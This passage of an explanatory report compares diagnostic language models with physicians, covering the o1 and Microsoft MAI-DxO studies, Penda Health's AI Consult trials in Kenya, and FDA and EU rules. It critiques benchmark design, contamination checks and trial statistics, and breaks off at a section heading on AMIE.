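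Patients will also find it easier to prove their case. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new duties to disclose evidence, and Reed Smith points to presumptions in the claimant's favor that the company must rebut. For example, a court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claims against the doctor still depend on national law, which usually requires fault.

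Doctors are liable only for careless mistakes, while the maker of a diagnostic program is liable for any defect, however careful it was. The maker of an accurate program could therefore pay for more errors than the doctors its program outperforms. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong diagnosis does not by itself prove a defect. The maker could cite a trial in which the program beat doctors as evidence that it was safe enough, and the patient could reply that the trial included few people with the same condition.

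### Whether a win over doctors would be enough

European device law requires clinical evidence for the program's intended purpose and patients, so a win on published teaching cases would not be enough. A comparison with doctors on such patients could be part of that evidence. In the United States, a company can often get a device cleared without comparing it with doctors, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Medical Device Network reports that many AI devices sold there have been tested mainly retrospectively or on fixed benchmarks. The FDA has noted that such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

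On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the agency is considering benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, because benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or patient populations. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five methods of confirmation, several of which resemble the early trials. The 1971 Leeds trial was what the FDA calls a shadow deployment, in which the program runs on real patients but its output stays hidden from the people treating them. The trial in eight English hospitals was a prospective study. INTERNIST-1's test on teaching cases would count only as a benchmark.

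For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A consensus may be hard to reach if the panel's members disagree as often as MYCIN's evaluators did.

The discussion paper does not change any rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it has drawn more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. One of the discussion paper's questions is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device companies, favors this because a study before launch tests only one version of a model on one group of patients. But an unsafe device may harm some patients before monitoring reveals the problem.

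The type of monitoring would matter too. Rerunning the original benchmark at intervals could show that an update had made the model worse. It would not have detected the Leeds program's loss of accuracy in the emergency department, because the patients there were different and the benchmark cases would have stayed the same. Independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real cases could have detected that loss if they had known the final diagnoses.

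## Language models against physicians on diagnostic cases, 2024–2026

Language models improve on the diagnostic programs of 1982. They take a case as a doctor wrote it, whereas INTERNIST-1's users had to translate each case into its fixed vocabulary. They also learn from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to build a knowledge base by hand, and researchers no longer need to exclude patients whose diseases are missing from one. But this training creates a new difficulty, because the text may include the test cases and their answers.

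One of the broadest tests against physicians involved o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported six experiments on o1 and its early release, o1-preview. According to *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the Science Media Centre's collection of outside researchers' comments, *Science* published the paper on April 30, 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, with "superhuman" no longer in the title.

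The preprint claimed superhuman performance in all six experiments. This table includes five of them, using the *Science* figures for the emergency patients and the preprint's figures for the rest.

| Experiment | Cases | Model | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching cases, correct diagnosis listed | 143 | 78.3% | not tested |
| Written reasoning, perfect scores | 20, each in four stages | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
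| Management, median score | 5 | 86% | 34% |
| Cases from the 1994 comparison of four programs, median score | 6 | 97% | 74% |
| Emergency patients, correct at triage | 76 | 67% | 55% and 50% |

The preprint's own numbers did not support so strong a claim. On the six cases from 1994, o1-preview led the physicians by an estimated 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. In the sixth experiment, which asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, o1-preview did about as well as the older GPT-4. It stood out from GPT-4 and the human practitioners only on a question about heart stress tests.

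The written reasoning result also needs care, because the scale grades how well someone documents their thinking, which language models are very good at. Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each list included when the patient first arrived. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of senior physicians, residents or GPT-4. This measure has more to do with patients' safety, but it covered only 18 cases, so the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

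### The teaching cases again

In their first experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used every clinicopathological conference (CPC) published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2021 and September 2024 that included a section on differential diagnosis. They gave o1-preview each case and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Two physicians scored each list from 0 to 5.

Across 143 cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% and first in 52%. For the same answers, epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a figure of 97.9% from the *Science* version. That figure includes near misses.

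One of the preprint's examples shows how much the choice matters. The patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. o1-preview ranked anthrax of the skin as the most likely diagnosis, tularemia second and the *Erysipelothrix* infection third. Its list earned full marks, and the preprint counts this among the cases that o1-preview diagnosed correctly and GPT-4 could not solve. A doctor deciding what to test for would have found the list useful, but its first diagnosis was wrong.

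The 1982 trial of INTERNIST-1 counted a tentative answer as correct only when the right disease was ranked first. Under roughly that rule, o1-preview scored 52%, and INTERNIST-1 would probably have found 41–44% of the major diagnoses in an unselected set of cases. The gain is smaller than one would expect from four decades of progress. But the comparison is very loose, because the older cases often had several diagnoses each, the newer ones may be harder, and INTERNIST-1's developers entered the findings themselves.

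No physicians took this part of the test, although the experts at the conferences could have served as comparators, as they had in 1982. Brodeur and colleagues instead compared o1-preview with GPT-4. On 70 shared cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% and GPT-4 in 72.9%. This is good evidence that the models were improving, but it does not show how they compare with doctors. INTERNIST-1's builders had also warned against using CPCs to validate a program for clinical use.

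### Five management cases and their rubric

o1-preview also had a very large lead on questions about management, or what to do next for the patient. The test used five cases, each with a description of a patient and a series of these questions. An earlier study had developed the cases and a scoring rubric with 25 physician experts, and had collected answers from hundreds of attempts by physicians. Physicians with their usual resources scored a median of 34%, those who also had GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and o1-preview scored 86%.

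Qualified doctors with internet access may well have missed a lot, but a score of only a third may understate what they knew. A rubric rewards what an answer contains, and a doctor may not write down a step that seems obvious. The rubric for the six diagnostic cases gave points for the final diagnosis, but also for findings that supported or opposed each suggested diagnosis and for up to three next steps. A model that writes everything out can therefore score higher than a busy doctor who would have treated the patient in the same way.

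Length alone can't explain the result, because GPT-4 also writes fluently and got less than half of o1-preview's score. The grading may have contributed. Two physicians marked the five new answers from o1-preview, while the scores for everyone else came from the earlier study. The graders must therefore have known whose work they were reading, and any generosity would have raised only the model's score. MYCIN's developers tried to avoid this problem by mixing the program's prescriptions with people's. Still, the marking would have to be extremely generous to produce a gap of 49 points (confidence interval 32 to 66). The model was probably better at this test, but it is much harder to say from five cases how much better it would be at managing patients.

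In comments to the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that physicians with GPT-4 had done no better than GPT-4 alone, and suggested that they may defer to its answers without thinking for themselves. That is possible, but the medians could also match for other reasons. For example, some physicians might have ignored good advice while others improved on bad advice. Showing deference would require comparing each physician's answers with what GPT-4 had told them.

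### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the strongest part of the paper because it used randomly selected patients instead of cases picked for being interesting. Brodeur and colleagues drew 80 people from those who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The preprint has results for 79 of them and the *Science* paper for 76. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, the team did not clean up the records before giving them to the model.

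The model and two internal medicine physicians each read what was in the record at three moments and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The preprint gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close:

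| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

To hide the source, the researchers used another language model to put all the lists in one format. An emergency physician checked 100 of the reformatted lists and found one error. For about 84% of the lists, each grader said they could not tell whether the author was a person or a model, so the blinding seems to have worked well.

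The triage percentages in *Science* mean that the model was correct on 51 patients, one physician on 42 and the other on 38. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's lead over the better physician runs from about 4 percentage points behind to 27 ahead. Comparing the answers patient by patient could narrow that range, but the preprint reports no significance test for this experiment. On admission, the model led the same physician by only three patients out of 79. Two physicians are also a small sample, and their scores differed by 10 points when they could read the emergency doctor's evaluation.

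The physicians compared with the model were internists who never saw the patients and worked from other people's notes. The comparison was fair in that the model had the same notes. But by the later stages the notes contained the treating doctors' reasoning and plans, and even the triage record had a field for a presumptive diagnosis. So the scores partly reflect the work of the nurses and doctors at the bedside, as the Leeds program's 91.8% partly reflected the registrars' examinations.

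Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". He pointed out to the Science Media Centre that the task was to write a list of diagnoses as a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The experiment could not have tested decisions about where to send patients well, because every patient in it had been admitted and none had been examined and sent home.

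Xing also criticized the paper for not analyzing where the model fails, or for whom. The model's errors might be concentrated among older patients or people who speak little English, and an average of 67% would hide that. With 25 errors at triage, such an analysis could have found only very large differences, which is a good reason to study more patients. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London doubted that results from Boston are good evidence of how the model would do with a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. Faisal has an interest in this conclusion because he leads a project to build a health model on British and European data, but the Leeds program's failures in Copenhagen and rural Norway support the concern.

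Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* quotes Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, telling NPR that the model works with the emergency department's messy data. That seems right for listing diagnoses from a record. QMR had put the correct disease in its first five for only 36–40% of the Calgary ward patients, and a trained physician had to enter each case. The patients and the grading differed between the studies, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two systems.

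### Microsoft's simulated patients

In a clinicopathological conference (CPC), someone has already asked the right questions and ordered most of the right tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tried to include that work in the evaluation. They turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation called SDBench. A physician or a program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis.

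A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and answers each request. It does not interpret results, and it refuses vague requests, so a player has to order a specific blood test instead of "blood work". When players requested tests that the patient never had, the gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fit the case, and players could not tell which results were invented.

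This fix is reasonable but risky, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. The preprint includes a transcript for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and it marks which answers the gatekeeper made up. When asked what medicines she took, the gatekeeper invented a list of six, including a hormone drug called desmopressin. Microsoft's system then asked why she was taking it, and the gatekeeper invented the answer that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a rare disorder that causes heavy urination. The real case mentioned thirst and heavy urination, so the invented answer was consistent with it, but a rare disorder is a much more useful clue than a symptom. A model with access to the diagnosis could easily invent a history that points towards it without stating it. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight and decided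 that none had leaked the diagnosis, though such a hint would be hard to spot.

The gatekeeper is also more forthcoming than many real patients. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. Microsoft's system asked whether he had drunk hand sanitizer, was told that he had, and confirmed it for $795. The question was a good one, but a real patient might have lied in response.

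A second language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that the core disease is right and any missing detail would leave treatment largely unchanged. The judge was o3, the model also used for Microsoft's best results, so it might have favored answers worded like its own. To check, the researchers had physicians grade 112 diagnoses, half from their system and half from people. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

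SDBench is stricter than the o1 experiment because it gives credit for a single answer, not a list. But it is also more lenient, because a player who suspects the right disease can order the test that confirms it and read the result before answering. The people and programs in earlier CPC tests had to answer without that result. These differences make it hard to compare scores from SDBench and the o1 experiment.

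### A panel of five and what it cost

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the others' work for consistency. After a discussion, they agree on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

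The researchers charged $300 for each visit, during which a player could ask any number of questions, and priced tests using the 2023 price list of one large American health system. In the preprint, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 79.9% correctly at about $2,400. Its accuracy rose to 85.5%, at $7,184, when several panels worked in parallel and another panel chose among their answers.

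The panel helped o3 mainly by reducing the cost of testing. It raised accuracy by one to seven points, depending on the version, and the cheapest version cut costs by more than two thirds. These savings are theoretical, because the prices leave out waiting times, biopsy risks and staff salaries. But the researchers priced everyone's tests the same way, so the relative costs are more believable than the dollar amounts.

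### Twenty-one generalists without a search engine

The 21 physicians in the preprint were right 19.9% of the time, which led Microsoft to describe its system as four times as accurate. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 36 cases each, all from the 56 most recent, and spent about 12 minutes on a case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible.

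The physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information. This was reasonable, since someone who searched for the details might have found the published case, but it meant the study tested what generalists could remember about diseases they might never have seen. In practice, a primary care physician who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, who would order tests to confirm or rule it out. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 6 Medicine* (2026) also noted that the physicians had worked without their usual tools.

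*Science* published a revised version on October 22, 2026, with a better comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

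Letting physicians look things up raised their score by 14 points and cut the system's advantage from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) therefore reported the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. On the emergency cases, the ratio was 1.7. The system hardly changed across these comparisons, and most of the difference in the headlines came from what the physicians were allowed to read and how unusual the cases were.

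A lead of 33 points on fairly typical cases is still very large. Specialists might have narrowed the gap, and a team of specialists might have narrowed it further, but neither took part. Many patients can't see a specialist, and for them a generalist with a textbook is a realistic comparison.

A more serious problem with the preprint is that none of its 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Including more physicians would not have fixed this. A program that always suspected something rare and serious would not be penalized on such a benchmark, but in a walk-in clinic it would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies. The emergency cases in the *Science* version are closer to ordinary practice, though a score for naming the expected diagnosis still does not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone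 who has none.

### Had the models seen the answers?

o1-preview had learned from text up to October 2023, so it could have read many of the 143 CPCs in advance. Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before and after that date and found 79.8% and 73.5%, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.59). Carneiro considered this evidence that contamination was unlikely, while accepting that only a study on future patients could exclude it.

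The check was weak because it included few new cases. The preprint's percentages fit only one split of the 143 cases, with 87 of 109 correct before the cut-off and 25 of 34 correct after it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower on the older cases to 23 points higher. Memory could therefore have added 20 points to the score on the older cases without the test detecting it.

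The new cases alone are more useful because the model could not have memorized them. It listed the correct diagnosis for 25 of 34, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 57% to 85%. Memorization might have raised the overall figure a little, but it can't be the main reason the model did well. The result on the six unreleased cases from 1994 supports the same conclusion.

Microsoft held back the 56 newest cases until the design of its system was final. MAI-DxO with o3 got 83.9% of these right. In one caption of the preprint, Microsoft describes the cases as provably outside the models' training data, but in the main text it says only that most of them appeared after the cut-off. Even so, a system that relied on memory should have done worse on these cases than on the full set, and MAI-DxO did slightly better.

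This reassurance may not apply to later models. By the time of the *Science* version, Microsoft had moved on to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), gives their scores. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the complex cases, and the panel added about four points. GPT-5.5 alone scored 72%, and the panel raised this to almost 87%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so its training data could have included every case published up to 2025. But if it had memorized them, it should have beaten GPT-5 when working alone, and it scored about seven points lower.

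The panel made little or no difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. It helped weaker models more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model from Google, rose from 46.4% to almost 69% on the complex cases. But Сизов points out that the gap between weak and strong models was larger than any gain from the panel. A hospital that wanted accuracy would therefore do better to choose a strong model than to build a panel from a weak one.

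### Changing the details of a case

A model can do well on cases it has never seen even if its answers depend on details that should not matter. Neither preprint reports altering a case to check whether the answer changed. *OpenEvidence errs safe side structured test triage recommendations* reports such a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' medical questions, on the simpler task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

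The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with objective clinical data and one without. They combined each of these 60 vignettes with 16 variations of demographic and contextual details to make 960 prompts, half about clear cases and half about borderline ones. The 480 prompts about clear cases produced 449 recommendations, of which 71.3% were correct.

| | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health, from an earlier study |
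| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies given too low an urgency | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Patients who could stay at home given too high an urgency | 68.0% | 64.8% |

OpenEvidence underrated far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, though it still underrated one in eight. Its advantage does not seem to come from treating everyone as an emergency, because the two tools overrated patients who could have stayed at home about equally often. Both told about two thirds of these patients to seek more care than they needed. Microsoft's 304 teaching cases included no patients with nothing urgent.

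## Language models used by doctors, clinics and patients

In most comparisons where language models outscored physicians, researchers gave the model a complete case. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. The model's advantage can disappear if that person leaves out facts it needs, ignores a right answer or follows a wrong one. It matters which of these happens, because the remedies conflict. Teaching users to trust the model more would lead them to ignore fewer right answers but follow more wrong ones.

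### Doctors with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six of the unreleased cases from 1994. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary references, and the rest had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Transcripts survive for 22 of the 25 doctors who had GPT-4, and all 22 had used it.

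The trial tested GPT-4, which is now long out of date, and its results did not rule out a benefit. Doctors who had the model were more likely to reach a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct (odds ratio 1.9, interval 0.9 to 4.0). The model alone scored 92%, but this came from only three runs through the six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. More than half of the doctors had never used such a model or used one less than once a month.

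Goh and colleagues suggested that unskilled prompting might explain the gap. A researcher gave GPT-4 the whole case, but doctors were free to enter only part of it, so missing facts are a plausible cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions that doctors may instead have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but notes that the trial tested neither explanation. Following wrong advice probably did little to lower the doctors' scores, because a model that scores 92% gives little of it, at least when it has all the facts.

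*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists this trial with two later ones. The last column below is the doctors' gain from having the model, as a share of the gap between the model and doctors without it.

| Task | Doctors without model | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of lead captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
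| Management, 92 doctors, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing possible diagnoses, 20 doctors, Google's PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

These shares are rough, and the diagnosis trial's confidence interval allows anything from a loss to about 44%. Still, the contrast with the management trial is striking, because both used GPT-4 and recruited similar doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes the management task as open-ended questions without clear right answers, on the same five cases later used to test o1-preview. The results may differ because a doctor can add a sensible step from the model to a management plan without giving anything up, but has to abandon one leading diagnosis to adopt another. Doctors with a model did not outscore the model alone in any of the three trials, so none met Miller's old goal of a doctor and a program doing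 better together than either could separately.

### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test from Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios describing everyday symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

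| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to a success rate of roughly 45%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

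The middle row of the table shows that, on average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more symptoms later. The participants had the full scenario in front of them throughout, so they had not forgotten the symptoms. They probably did not know which ones mattered, and the models did not always ask.

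The models also caused some of the errors. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The rate of naming a relevant condition fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. When the model named a relevant condition, the participant listed one no more than about half the time. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain this, because the models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, so picking from the model's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well.

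There is less direct evidence that participants followed wrong advice, although one justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". But chatbot users did worse at naming conditions than people who had no chatbot, and leaving out facts or ignoring right answers should not have caused that. So either some of them followed wrong suggestions or they used the chatbot instead of something better, such as the NHS website.

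The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap between models and users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model answering alone could improve its chances by listing more. The scoring does not explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. Performance on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams was no better at predicting how people would do. Microsoft's SDBench also uses a language model in place of the patient, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a system would question a real patient.

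### The button version of AI Consult

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both old and new kinds of decision support. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2019–2020, Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic records. Adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, during which Penda also made other efforts to improve quality. This was a success for a rule-based system, but the system did not cover most of the problems patients came in with.

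In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o when the clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers its use from July to September 2024. The research team included staff from Penda itself, the global health nonprofit PATH and a Kenyan research institute. Clinicians used the button in 47% of consultations. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these and judged that the advice followed local guidelines in 99%, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62%.

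The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it wholly or partly in 67 of them (58%). Clinicians took up good advice less often. When their original notes contained a risk to the patient, the model led them to remove or reduce it in the final notes only 22% of the time. In 362 records, the clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

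On these figures, clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, but the comparison probably makes them look more gullible than they were. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the most serious cases and found that many were omissions, for example where the model had endorsed a wrong test or drug already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following advice that removes a risk always requires a change of plan. Some clinicians did follow wrong advice that was new to them, and in one published example this led to an unnecessary antibiotic. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

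This study supports two of the explanations. Clinicians often ignored right answers and, much less often, followed wrong ones. The study had no group of clinicians without the tool, so it cannot show whether the tool improved care overall.

### Traffic lights and coaching

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians didn't have to ask for advice. From January 2025, AI Consult checked the notes whenever a clinician moved on from an important field. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked a moderate concern that the clinician could choose to view. A red pop-up required an acknowledgment before the clinician could continue.

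Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to the new version of the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to these clinicians with 18,990 visits to the others. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

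The new version made little difference in its first month. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved, and ran the model silently in the control group to get a comparable figure. The rate started at 35–40% in both groups. Staff who shadowed clinicians found that the model was often too slow to be useful, so engineers cut its average response time to under three seconds. Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

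The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Type of error | Without tool | With tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in first month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

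The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment are small enough to be due to chance, but the later ones are not. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see the alerts, and hardly changed in the other group. Raters still judged that about half of the visits with the tool contained a treatment error.

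It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the model, because only the clinicians with the tool received the coaching and personal scores. De Dombal's group had the same difficulty with feedback at Leeds. The raters also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record it would look worse than one whom the tool had prompted to record it. Fuller notes could explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors, but they are a less convincing explanation for the reduction in wrong diagnoses and wrong drugs.

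In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Two patients died in cases that Korom and colleagues reviewed, and the model had issued red alerts about both. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the control group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, and the model recommended giving oxygen. The infant's clinician had access to the tool, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm.

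### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a trial that began in April 2025 and tested whether the same tool helps patients. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. No OpenAI employee was among the authors, though several authors worked for Penda or PATH. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR republished by Michigan Public.

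The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

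The NPR story described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Both figures can be right because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects where patients went. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

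The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. As *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* explains, the researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few treatments in primary care could achieve that. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 participants.

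The results for quality of care were clearer. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times higher with the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. But the tool did not improve how clinicians treated high blood pressure, malnutrition or fever. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is accurate, but the trial was designed to measure patient outcomes, and the article reports below the headline that these did not change significantly.

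The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 716. Only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so following bad advice can explain few of those 716 decisions. Most of the lost benefit must have come from good advice that clinicians did not fully follow. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for using the tool.

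Sometimes a clinician followed the advice and the patient clearly benefited. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong. Clinicians may pass over so many of them partly because they often don't help.

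### AMIE and real patients

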